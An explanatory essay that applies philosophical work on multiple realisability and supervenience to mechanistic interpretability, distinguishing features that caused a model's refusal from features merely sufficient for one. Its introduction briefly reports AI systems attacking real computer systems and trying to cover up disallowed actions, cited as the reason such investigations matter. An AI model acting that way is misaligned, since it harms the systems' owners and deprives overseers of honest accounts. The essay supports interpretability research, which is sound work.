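# Multiple realisability and finding the internal features responsible for a model's behaviour

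## The question and the terms needed to state it

Multiple realisability is the idea that one property can have different bases, each enough to produce it. The idea entered the philosophy of mind in 1967, when Hilary Putnam used it against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts, Putnam pointed out that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem capable of pain, although their nervous systems differ so much that they are unlikely to share a "pain state".

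A similar situation arises with artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore search trained networks for the internal parts that produce a behaviour, and more than one part of a network may be able to produce it.

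Suppose a language model refuses a request. A researcher finds a signal inside the network that seems to represent "harmful request". When the researcher artificially strengthens this signal, the model refuses harmless requests too. This shows that the signal can cause a refusal, but not that it caused the original one, since a different signal could have done so.

The difference matters most when someone wants to explain a particular incident. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing need at the AI company Anthropic to investigate unwanted behaviour by AI systems, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The field's tools are designed for the same purpose. For example, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025)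 presents software for finding the features "causally responsible for a given LLM output" (an LLM is a large language model).

### Two lamps on a desk

A desk has an electric lamp and an oil lamp, each bright enough to read by on a dark evening. Having the electric lamp on is a *sufficient* condition for a legible page, because the page is legible whenever that lamp is on. It is not a *necessary* condition, because the oil lamp would also make the page legible. This sufficiency depends on the surroundings, because the electric lamp is enough only while the power supply works. Similarly, a signal in a network is enough to produce a behaviour only while the rest of the network operates as usual.

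Talk of conditions can also blur the difference between causes and evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* illustrates this with the sentence "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar." The sentence is true if Lambert's contributions make every seminar good, but also if Lambert says little and has a knack for choosing good seminars. Lambert's presence is a reason *why* the seminar was good in the first case, and only a reason for *thinking* that it was good in the second. Similarly, a signal inside a network might appear before every refusal because it causes refusals, or because it accompanies whatever does. Turning the signal on would produce a refusal only if the signal is a cause, and claims about what a feature can do use "sufficient" in this causal sense.

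Even causal sufficiency concerns what would happen, whereas the question about the original refusal concerns what did happen. Philosophers draw a related distinction between *types* and *tokens*. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* gives the example of a note reading "Remember: homework, homework, homework!", which contains two word types and four word tokens (individual inscriptions). Likewise, refusing a dangerous request is a type of behaviour, and the refusal that one user received at one moment is a token of it. "The electric lamp lights the desk" is a claim about types of event. A thousand trials could confirm it without showing that the electric lamp, and not the oil lamp, lit the desk last Tuesday.

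The remaining term is *realisation*. A lower-level state realises a property when, on a given occasion, having the property consists in being in that state. For example, on Monday a desk's having a reading light on may consist in an electric lamp being on, and on Tuesday it may consist in an oil lamp burning. The lamp's state is the realiser, or basis, of the property. It causes the page to be bright, but it does not cause the desk to have a light on, because that evening having a light on consists in the lamp's being in that state.

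Both relations occur in neural networks. A pattern of activity can realise the network's representation of "harmful request", and that activity can then cause a refusal. The representation may have several possible realisers and the refusal several possible causes, so a researcher can find a possible realiser or a possible cause that played no part on the occasion in question.

Philosophers speak of multiple *realisation* when a property has different realisers and of multiple *realisability* when it could have them. They usually require that the realisers differ in some relevant way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on the mushroom bodies in bees. A person's two kidneys are duplicates, which Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, does not count as multiple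 realisation. This restriction makes little difference to questions of responsibility, because one can still ask which of two identical lamps lit a page.

### Three ways of having many bases

In biology, *degeneracy* is the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. Figdor applies the term to the brain and says the different elements may be found across individuals, within one individual at different times, or within one individual at the same time. These three cases have different implications for which internal features are responsible for a behaviour.

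**Different systems.** One reader owns only an electric lamp and a neighbour owns only an oil lamp, so each reads by a single lamp on any given evening. Human and bee memory fit this pattern, and so would two networks that perform the same task by different internal methods. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this possibility often motivates researchers to look inside networks, because many algorithms can solve the same task and success does not reveal which one a network uses.

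**One system on different occasions.** A reader with both lamps uses the electric one on Monday and the oil one during Tuesday's power cut. Brains seem to vary in this way. Figdor reports that brain scans often show different areas active in the same person at different times within the same experimental set-up. A language model might refuse one request because a signal for violence is active and another because a signal for fraud is. Each refusal would have a single responsible basis, but a researcher who studied only the first would be wrong to apply its explanation to the second.

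**One system at the same moment.** Here both lamps are available on the same evening. Figdor distinguishes systems that are active together from latent ones, which operate only if the usual system fails. When the oil lamp is burning and a sensor would switch on the electric lamp if the flame went out, only the oil lamp lights the page. Philosophers call this *preemption*. When both lamps are on, each is enough to light the page, so neither is needed. This is *overdetermination*, and the question "which lamp lit the page?" may have no single answer.

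The claim that several things could each serve as a basis at some moment differs from the claim that several are at work together, though the two are easy to confuse. The philosopher Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that mental states might be multiply realisable even in one person, given the structure of that person's nervous system at a single moment. His suggestion concerns which states could realise, say, a belief, and it is compatible with exactly one of them doing so whenever the person has the belief. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* gives an everyday example of the same form, in which either hand can lift a cup but people normally use one.

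The same-moment case may arise in artificial systems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) considers a mouse in a grid that learns to search for cheese, and argues that even a single system may contain several algorithms that implement the search. One might look for something yellow, which would lead the mouse to the same squares as a search for cheese as long as all the cheese in the grid is yellow.

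### Inside a neural network

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Its basic unit is the neuron. In a simple design, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's *activation* on that input. The whole list of numbers that a layer outputs is also called an activation. Training adjusts the weights, and a large model has billions of them.

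Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into words and fragments of words (engineers also call these "tokens", but not in the philosophical sense of particular occurrences) and maintains a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, for each position in the text. Two kinds of component read from the residual stream and write to it. *Attention heads* bring in information from other positions. *Multi-layer perceptrons*, or MLPs, transform the information at a single position. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the units inside MLPs.

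The residual stream is a running sum. If *h* is the stream as it enters a layer, *a* the combined output of the layer's attention heads and *m* the output of its MLP block, then the stream leaves the layer as *h* + *a* + *m*. Barez and colleagues show that, apart from a rescaling step, the stream at any depth therefore equals the initial encoding of the text plus everything the components have added so far.

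A *direction* is a weighted combination of the numbers in an activation, treated as one axis. To measure how far an activation points along a direction, one multiplies the matching entries and adds the products. For the activation (2, 0, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the result is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.

An additive design can hold several bases at once. Suppose a model refuses whenever the residual stream measures more than 1 along some direction, and that an attention head adds 1.2 and an MLP block adds 1.5, for a total of 2.7. Either contribution is enough alone, so the model still refuses if we delete just one. If each component added only 0.6, the total would be 1.2 and the model would still refuse, but neither contribution would be enough alone, so deleting either would stop the refusal.

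### Features and circuits

A *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, in a neuron, a direction or a group of neurons. Researchers often use the word more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions, the nodes of a circuit, and the dictionary elements of a sparse autoencoder as things they call features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary of directions.

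Williams and colleagues trace part of the confusion to a distinction that philosophers of mind draw between the *content* of a representation and its *vehicle*. The content of a feature can be the Golden Gate Bridge, for example. The vehicle is whatever carries that content inside the network, and only the vehicle takes part in the computation. One content can have several vehicles, which is multiple realisation within a single network. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that can steer a model towards or away from refusing, but Barez and colleagues warn that this direction is not necessarily the only way the model represents refusal.

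Researchers also disagree about which units are best to study. Many turned from neurons to directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so has to overlap them. But more recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the entries of sparse autoencoders. Cammarata also argues, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field misread the early evidence for arbitrary mixing.

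Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" in two unrelated settings: when the prompt is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels, and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The problem of several bases remains even when neurons are legible. They also found that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

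A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with a behaviour. Barez and colleagues divide the search for circuits into two lines of work, roughly along the distinction between types and tokens. Capability circuits are small sets of components that suffice to reproduce a behaviour across a collection of inputs. Query-level circuits trace how features led to the output on one input. A successful capability circuit shows that its components can produce the behaviour across the collection, but not whether they did so on each input.

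### Interventions

Observation alone rarely shows whether a signal causes a behaviour or only accompanies it. Researchers therefore intervene by changing an internal value while the network runs, keeping the input fixed, and seeing how the output changes. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. *Patching* copies a component's activation from a run on one chosen input into a run on another. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations.

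The lamps illustrate what such experiments can establish. Switching on the electric lamp in a dark room proves that it is sufficient, but doesn't show what lit the room the night before. Putting out the oil lamp while the electric one is on leaves the page legible, which proves that the oil lamp was not necessary that evening. It doesn't follow that the oil lamp had been contributing no light. This inference is even more clearly wrong if the electric lamp came on only because its sensor detected that the flame had gone out. In that case the oil lamp had been providing all the light, and the experiment itself caused the electric lamp to replace it.

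### Responsible and merely sufficient features

A feature is *responsible* for a behaviour on an input if its activity produced the behaviour on that input. A feature is *merely sufficient* if it would produce the behaviour when set to the right value but did not produce it on that input. Both definitions are relative to an input, so the same feature can be responsible for a model's refusal of one request and merely sufficient for its refusal of another.

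A feature can be active without being responsible for the behaviour. Even if it would be enough at full strength, it may have been only faintly active, or later components may have cancelled its contribution. A responsible feature also doesn't have to be sufficient by itself. In the example where two components each added 0.6, they produced the refusal together. The case where they added 1.2 and 1.5 is harder, because one could call each component responsible or only the pair, and the choice depends on which theory of causation one accepts.

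The answer also depends on how one divides the network into parts. Sparse autoencoders yield more or fewer features depending on the researcher's settings, and Williams and colleagues doubt that any single division is the true one. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. So one researcher may attribute a refusal to a direction and another may attribute it to a group of neurons without contradiction, if the activity along the direction consists of the activity of those neurons. Similarly, one person can say that an oil lamp lights a page and another that its burning wick does without disagreeing, whereas someone who says that an electric lamp lights it is making a rival claim.

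## Whether one property can have many physical bases

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed the "identity theory", which holds that sensations are brain processes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this relationship to the one between water and H₂O, where all water is H₂O and all H₂O is water. If the theory is right, a scientist who finds the physical basis of a mental state in one species has found it in every species. Putnam attacked the theory, and much of the dispute since then has been about whether two physical bases really differ and whether they really produce the same thing. The same questions arise when someone reports that a network can produce a behaviour in two ways.

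### Putnam's argument

Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States* (the later title of his 1967 paper), asks whether pain is a brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his argument in this form:

1. At least some mental kinds are multiply realisable by distinct physical kinds.
2. If a mental kind is multiply realisable by distinct physical kinds, it cannot be identical to any one of them.
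3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an opponent has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion is less of a problem for their view than it seems.

The premise about identity is easier to defend. If pain were brain state A, nothing could be in pain without being in A. An octopus in pain while in state B but not A would therefore show that pain is not A. Likewise, a human in pain while in A but not B would show that pain is not B.

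The premise that mental kinds are multiply realisable is an empirical claim. Putnam supported it by describing what the identity theory requires. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs must all be in the same physical-chemical state when they feel pain, and no creature incapable of pain could ever be in that state. By law of nature, any extraterrestrial that feels pain would have to be in it too. Putnam conceded that such a state might exist. He thought the eyes of octopuses and mammals had evolved separately but ended up physically almost identical, so evolution might also have arrived at a single pain state. But the identity theory covers every psychological state, so one counterexample would refute it. If mammals and octopuses both get hungry, and hunger has a different physical basis in each, the theory is false. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists.

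He did not produce one from brain research. Figdor notes that intuition and analogy are still a primary means of arguing for multiple realisation in existing creatures. Many later critics have attacked this part of the argument.

Putnam proposed that pain is a *functional* state. An organism can be described by a table that gives, for each internal state and set of sensory inputs, the probability of each possible next state and output. The table does not specify what the states are made of, so a brain and an electronic device could both fit it. Putnam argued that similar behaviour is a good reason to suspect similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. We would not count an animal as thirsty unless its behaviour seemed directed towards drinking, so thirsty animals of all species must have at least roughly similar functional organisation.

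An identity theorist could reply that pain is the state of being in A *or* in B. Putnam dismissed this as an ad hoc move that nobody had to take seriously, and gave no further reason.

### Fodor on laws and disjunctions

Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, supplied a reason, and extended the argument from pain to every science other than basic physics. He started from a standard account of how one science reduces to another. Suppose psychology or economics contains a law that situations of kind *S*₁ bring about situations of kind *S*₂. To reduce it to physics, one needs three further laws:

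- a "bridge law" that something is *S*₁ if and only if it is *P*₁, where *P*₁ is a physical kind;
- a bridge law that something is *S*₂ if and only if it is *P*₂;
- a physical law that *P*₁ brings about *P*₂.

Fodor's example of a law that resists this treatment is Gresham's law in economics, the principle that bad money drives out good. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills, and some signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be a long list joined by "or", and it would be an enormous coincidence if that list matched any kind used in physics.

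Fodor therefore allowed looser bridge statements, in which *S*₁ corresponds to *P*₁ or *P*₂ or any of a series of other physical kinds. For example, "Having a reading light on makes a page legible" is true in general, but different physical laws explain it for each desk lamp. On Monday it holds because of laws about electric current, and on Tuesday because of laws about burning oil.

Fodor denied that the list of routes is itself a law, even a long one. He said it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat, but not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. In his view, joining two laws with "or" gives a true statement but not a new law, and joining two kinds with "or" does not give a new kind.

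Multiple realisability is still compatible with the weaker doctrine that Fodor called *token physicalism*, which holds that every particular mental event is a physical event, though events of one mental type may belong to many physical types. Fodor also noted that a general law linking *S*₁ to *S*₂ can have exceptions without any physical law being broken, because some realisers of *S*₁ may not physically lead to *S*₂. Two states can therefore realise the same property but have different effects.

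### Identities within a species

David Lewis answered Putnam in 1969 by comparing pain to a winning lottery number, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. "There is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem inconsistent until we add "per week", "this week" and "last week" respectively. In the same way, pain can be one physical state in human nervous systems and another in those of molluscs. Lewis could accept that pain has many physical bases because he identified it with a particular physical state only within a given kind of nervous system.

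Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, made this idea precise. Anything that has a mental property *M* at some time belongs at that time to a type of physical structure *T* and has a physical property *P*, and it is a law that *P* is necessary and sufficient for *M* in systems of type *T*. Kim thought that other philosophers had been too quick to settle for sufficiency. An engineer who builds a system with a given psychology has to control when each state is absent as well as when it is present, and a condition that is only sufficient does not give that control.

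Temperature supports this reply. In a gas, it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where a lattice restricts the molecules to vibrating, it is their mean maximal kinetic energy. It has a different basis in a plasma, and even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature. Patricia Churchland and other philosophers of science pointed out that temperature is therefore multiply realised, yet is still a textbook example of successful reduction to physics. Physicists reduced it separately for each state of matter.

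So multiple realisation rules out identifying pain with a single physical state in all creatures that feel it, but it still allows some kinds of reduction. Kim argued that it also rules out something Fodor wanted to keep.

### Jade, and what one realiser can tell us about another

Jade turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Kim supposes that people have examined millions of samples of jade, all of them green, and then learn from the records that every one was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. "Jade is green" therefore lacks a usual mark of a law, that observed cases support predictions about new ones. Philosophers call a property that supports such predictions *projectible*.

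Ned Block (1996) illustrates the reasoning with a medical example in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*. Suppose ibuprofen helped arthritis patients in 50,000 recorded cases. Each of those patients also fits the description "has arthritis or lupus". If that description were projectible, the records would support the claim that ibuprofen helps people with lupus. This is absurd, because the records contain no information about lupus.

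Kim applied this to pain. Suppose psychologists establish that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. This is true of humans because of how human brains are wired. Martians with a different wiring might not react in the same way, so the human evidence does not carry over to them. On this view there can be a theory of human pain and a theory of reptilian pain, but no general theory of pain. Fodor had argued from multiple realisation that psychology is an independent science, and Kim argued from the same premise that it is not one science at all. (Kim also has a separate argument that a property's basis leaves the property itself no causal work to do.)

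An obvious objection is that one can split any kind in two. Emeralds are either African or non-African, but "emeralds are green" is still a law. Kim replied that African and non-African emeralds resemble each other in the relevant respects, whereas jadeite and nephrite do not. His argument therefore depends on how different the realisers are.

Block thinks the physical bases of a property will often differ less than Kim supposes. His Disney Principle holds that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. Teacups think and talk in Walt Disney films, but a real thinker needs more structure than a teacup. One can build a simple logic gate out of cats, mice and cheese, but there may be very few ways to build something that thinks. Natural selection also tends to make the bases similar, because unrelated species face similar problems. If evolution gave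 humans a link between random pain and anxiety, there is some reason to expect it in other evolved creatures. Block admits that his examples of specific limits are guesses. He also expects physical bases to vary more than designs do, because natural selection favours whatever does the job, however it does it.

Neither philosopher gives a rule for deciding in advance whether a finding about one realiser will hold for another. Whether it does depends on whether the finding comes from something the realisers share. If a network has two unrelated ways of refusing a request, even many experiments on one are little help in predicting how the other would respond to the same change.

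### One system from moment to moment

Species-specific identities work only if the members of a species share a physical basis. In 1978 Block questioned whether they do, and the philosopher Ronald Endicott later gathered evidence that the human brain can use different structures for the same function after injury, during development or when the demands of a task change. Block adds that different people's brains implement some capacities, such as reading, in different ways. Horgan suggests that the basis may vary even within one person at a single moment.

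An identity theorist has to narrow the claim from human pain to one person's pain if the physical basis of pain varies between people, and to that person's pain at one moment if it also varies within a person over time. Block objected that psychology would then lose almost all of its generalisations, since a law about one person at one moment does not generalise to anything. Antireductionists replaced Putnam's premise about identity with the more ambitious premise that psychology cannot be reduced to any physical science if mental kinds are multiply realisable in a single system over time.

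The philosopher John Bickle used temperature as a counterexample. In a sealed container of gas at a steady temperature, the positions and velocities of the molecules change constantly, so indefinitely many arrangements realise the same temperature in the same gas, one after another. Physicists have still reduced the gas's temperature to the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, because all those arrangements have the same mean kinetic energy. The example shows that variation in fine detail doesn't prevent reduction when the arrangements share such a quantity, but it gives no reason to think that the physical bases of every mental state share one.

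Bickle and Kim also questioned the evidence from injured brains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recovery after damage tends to follow a regular course, and the recovered ability is usually much worse than the original. Someone who can speak again after a brain injury, but only haltingly, may not be performing quite the same function with a different part of the brain.

Kim allowed for alternative mechanisms within one system. In that case, *P* in his definition is a disjunction of the alternatives, and the system has *M* whenever it has at least one of them. The law remains exact, but someone who knows it and sees that the system has *M* can infer only that at least one alternative is present, not which one is the basis on that occasion.

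### Matching the grain

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that much of the apparent evidence for multiple realisation comes from describing minds in less detail than brains. Philosophers classify mental states coarsely, so that a human and an octopus both count as being in pain even though they react differently, but classify brain states so finely that small physical differences produce different kinds. Bechtel and Mundale held that if philosophers used the same level of detail for both, each kind of mental state would match one kind of brain state.

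In the case of the two lamps, if "having a light on" covers any light, we can describe its physical basis just as loosely, as a hot body that glows, which fits both the bulb's filament and the soot in the oil flame. If we separate filament from flame, we can also separate the kinds of light, because the flame's light is yellower and flickers.

Bechtel and Mundale added an argument from scientific practice. Neuroscientists study monkeys to learn about human vision, and have used anatomy to break vision down into component functions. Bechtel and Mundale thought this would make little sense if each species realised vision in its own way. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa replied that multiple realisation does not rule out comparing the brains of different species. Figdor pointed out that neuroscientists use the concept of degeneracy, so they do not all assume that each function has a single basis.

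McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, raise a different difficulty. Bechtel and Mundale define a brain area partly by its function, which helps them find the same area in different animals. To cover artificial neural networks as well, the definition would have to be wholly functional. "Prefrontal cortex", for instance, would have to mean whatever carries out planning and control. One could then say that this kind of control always has the same basis, but that basis would itself be multiply realisable, in nerve cells or in silicon.

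Everyone in this exchange can get the answer they want by choosing the grain of description, so a claim of multiple realisation means little until its author says which grain is relevant and why. Several critics have tried to provide a standard for choosing the grain.

### Corkscrews and eyes

Lawrence Shapiro proposed in 2000 that two things count as different realisations only if they differ in the properties that enable them to do the job. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are therefore not different realisations of a corkscrew. He argued that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one aren't either, because both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork and their other differences don't matter.

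Some corkscrews do work differently. One lifts the cork with a lever, while another draws it out as the user keeps turning a screw. These seem to be a real case of multiple realisation. Shapiro replied with a dilemma. If two realisers share most of the properties that matter for the function, they are not really different. If they share few of them, little is true of both, and there is no good scientific reason to place them in a single kind. The generalisations that remain are what he called "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

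Carl Gillett objected that Shapiro had assumed a *flat* view of realisation, in which the realised property and its realisers belong to the same object. A corkscrew's power to pull corks and its rigidity, for example, both belong to the corkscrew. On the *dimensioned* view, which Gillett thinks scientists use, the realisers can belong to the object's parts. A corkscrew's rigidity depends on the properties of its atoms and the bonds between them, which both differ between steel and aluminium. Even Shapiro's example of a trivial difference could then count as multiple realisation of rigidity. Gillett complained that Shapiro never defended the flat view against this alternative.

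According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aizawa replies by pointing to "compensatory differences", where a change in one underlying property offsets a change in another. For example, a wire's resistance rises with its length and falls with its cross-sectional area, so doubling both gives a wire with the same resistance. The two wires share a resistance even though they differ in properties that affect it. The laws that hold for both are not dull, since they include everything that engineers can calculate from a wire's resistance. Such cases escape Shapiro's dilemma, but it remains open how many mental properties resemble resistance in this way.

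According to Mark Couch, a defender of multiple realisation has to prove both that the physical states are different in type and that the functions are the same in type. An opponent can attack either claim. Couch used the example of octopus and primate eyes, which have different light-sensitive pigments and retinas and focus light in different ways. They therefore respond to different stimuli and at different speeds, so their functions are similar but not the same. Putnam had mentioned octopus and mammalian eyes as having nearly identical *structures*. The eyes are poor evidence for multiple realisation on either description, because they have one basis if their structures are alike, and on Couch's account their functions differ if their structures do.

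A defender of multiple realisability can reply that two systems can share a function without performing it in exactly the same way. No two human eyes respond identically, yet biologists say they perform the same function. This reply is reasonable, but the defender must then say how much difference in performance to ignore.

### Polger and Shapiro's criteria

The "job description" for multiple realisation, according to Polger and Shapiro, in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, is to be incompatible with brain-based theories of the mind. Mere variety doesn't do that job, because no two brains are alike and identity theorists have always known it. The criteria that the two philosophers developed, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through publications of 2012 and 2016, come to four conditions:

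1. The science that studies the realised property places the two systems in the same kind.
2. The science that studies the realisers places them in different kinds.
3. The differences between the realisers contribute to the function that the systems share. They are different ways of doing the same thing.
4. Those differences go beyond the ones that make individual systems perform the function slightly better, worse or otherwise differently.

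Differently coloured corkscrews fail the third condition, because colour contributes nothing to pulling corks.

An experiment on ferrets is a harder test. Researchers rerouted the nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex instead of the visual cortex. The animals could still see, but they did significantly worse than normal ferrets at telling visual stimuli apart. The case looks like multiple realisation because psychologists would say that both groups have vision, and anatomists would say that different parts of the cortex produce it. Polger and Shapiro think the difference in the brains accounts only for the difference in how well the ferrets see, so the case fails the fourth condition. The second condition is also in doubt because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, the auditory cortex developed some of the distinctive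 anatomy of visual cortex.

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, objected that the fourth condition would probably exclude many cases of biological *robustness*, in which a system keeps working after its lower-level mechanisms change. Biologists study robustness because they think it reveals something important about living systems, so a definition that excludes these cases may be too strict. Polger and Shapiro answered that they do not object to the study of function, only to inferring from it that a system is multiply realisable.

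The criteria are also hard to apply consistently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Polger and Shapiro denied in 2012 that camera eyes and compound eyes (such as those of insects) are a case of multiple realisation, but accepted in 2016 that these eyes are. The criteria make clear what someone has to show, but anyone applying them still has to choose a grain of description.

Polger and Shapiro also pointed out that two systems can behave alike in the same circumstances without sharing a psychological function. Similar outputs could come from one function with two physical bases, or from two functions that happen to agree in the cases observed.

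### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Biologists discuss this subject under the name degeneracy. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology, from the genetic code, where different triplets of bases specify the same amino acid, to immune systems and whole populations. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, distinguish degeneracy from redundancy in a technical sense. Redundant elements are interchangeable, so whatever disables one disables the others, whereas degenerate elements do the same job in some conditions but behave differently in others.

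The best-known numbers come from a simulation that Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder published in 2004. It modelled the pyloric circuit, a small group of nerve cells that generates a rhythm in the stomach of crustaceans. They varied the strengths of seven connections and the internal properties of three classes of cell, which gave about 20 million versions of the circuit. They then scored each version's output against 15 criteria drawn from recordings of real animals. About 2% of the circuits, or some 400,000, met all of them. Among these successful circuits, the strength of connections varied about a hundredfold.

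This is much firmer evidence than an intuition about octopuses, because both the output and the underlying parameters were measured. It also shows why averages can mislead. Suppose a rhythm depends on the product of two connection strengths. A circuit with strengths of 1 and 9 and another with 9 and 1 both have a product of 9, but a circuit with the average strengths, 5 and 5, has a product of 25 and would behave quite differently. Paclet and Duprat cite a similar warning about neuroscience, that averaging over individuals can produce a configuration that matches none of them.

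All 20 million simulated circuits had the same basic components, so an identity theorist could still describe the successful ones as a single mechanism with many settings, much as Bickle described the gas. The researchers also ran each circuit in only one condition. As Paclet and Duprat point out, this establishes how many solutions there are and how far apart they lie, but not whether they are equivalent. One connection was weak in all the successful circuits, while most of the others varied freely, which hints that not all of the parameters are interchangeable.

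In 2021, Powell and colleagues published an experiment on another crab circuit, which controls the gastric mill, the part of the stomach that grinds food. Researchers can start the circuit's rhythm by stimulating a particular nerve cell or by applying a peptide. The two methods produce comparable rhythms but recruit different cells. When the researchers added a hormone, the two rhythms diverged. They confirmed that the hormone acted on the same electrical current in the same cell both times, so the divergence had to come from a difference in the mechanisms that generated the rhythms. A signal from a sensory nerve, by contrast, affected both rhythms in similar ways.

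An experimenter who had tried only the sensory signal would have seen no sign of two mechanisms. Their output was identical under normal conditions, and a disturbance can distinguish two mechanisms only if it affects something that differs between them. Researchers have since begun to measure similar variation across trained neural networks.

### Why realisers are still worth studying

McGrath and Russin distinguish two kinds of autonomy that psychology might have. It has *ontological autonomy* if its kinds, such as memory or pain, are not identical to any physical kinds. It has *methodological autonomy* if psychologists can and should study those kinds without looking at what realises them. Many philosophers and psychologists have concluded that if a property can have many physical bases, studying any one of them is pointless for understanding the property, and they often compare the mind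 to software that can run on different hardware. McGrath and Russin argue that this conclusion confuses the two kinds of autonomy. They accept that multiple realisation supports ontological autonomy, given some plausible assumptions such as Fodor's view of disjunctions, but deny that it supports methodological autonomy at all.

Their example is chess, which people can play with a traditional set, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. A piece is a pawn because of its starting position and legal moves, and pawns have no physical property in common. Someone who studies chess strategy can therefore ignore what the pieces are made of. Using pawns to control the centre of the board is good strategy whether the pawns are plastic or icons on a screen.

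But physical details are valuable to an observer who has to work out the rules by watching people play. If the pieces in the front row are all the same size and shape, this suggests that they all move in the same way. A game played with coconuts would probably lack this clue, but the clue is no less valuable in a game that has it. The physical details were useless to the strategist because the strategist already knew the rules, not because of multiple realisability.

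McGrath and Russin think that scientists who study the mind are in the observer's position. They think the brain's usefulness to these scientists depends on whether what they find there can be interpreted in terms of function, not on how many other things could perform the same function. This counts against both sides of the older debate, which assume that multiple realisation would make the study of realisers irrelevant. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks might be "mere implementations" of thought, which psychologists could ignore. Bechtel and Mundale argued that brain research is clearly useful to psychologists, and that mental states therefore cannot be multiply realised.

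Artificial networks are a good test because nobody writes their rules in advance. If a language model handles grammar using something like the sentence structures linguists describe, researchers can examine which operations it uses and whether it needed them built in or could learn them from data. The answers might lead linguists to revise their theories, even though another model or a human brain could realise the same structures differently.

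The observer can assume that pawns move forward in every chess set, but has to check which pieces are the pawns in each new set, because they may not be small and round-headed as they were in the last one.

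## Supervenience and whether the property or its basis is the cause

Even if a property can have many physical bases, it cannot change unless something physical changes too. A desk cannot lose its reading light while every lamp, wire and flame around it stays exactly as it was. Philosophers call this *supervenience*, a term Donald Davidson brought into the philosophy of mind in 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) summarises the core idea in the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". A and B are sets of properties, and A supervenes on B when the slogan is true of them.

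In the encyclopedia's example, a forger copies a painting by El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, so this arrangement supervenes on the molecules, but the price does not, because the copy will sell for much less.

The slogan allows B-differences without A-differences, so supervenience is compatible with multiple realisation. For example, two desks can both be lit by quite different lamps.

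### Weak, strong and global supervenience

Philosophers distinguish several versions of the slogan by what each one compares. They call the ways things could have been "possible worlds", and the actual world is one of them.

- A *weakly* supervenes on B if, within any single possible world, two things that are exactly alike in their B-properties are also alike in their A-properties.
- A *strongly* supervenes on B if the same is true even when the two things are in different possible worlds.
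- A *globally* supervenes on B if any two whole worlds with the same pattern of B-properties also have the same pattern of A-properties.

A property can supervene weakly on a basis without supervening strongly on it. Suppose two people have asserted exactly the same propositions. If they live in the same world, either both have said something true or neither has, but if they live in different worlds, it may be that only one has, because the facts differ. Having said something true therefore supervenes weakly, but not strongly, on what one has asserted. An experimenter needs strong supervenience, because weak supervenience does not guarantee that the same basis would bring the same property if other things had been different.

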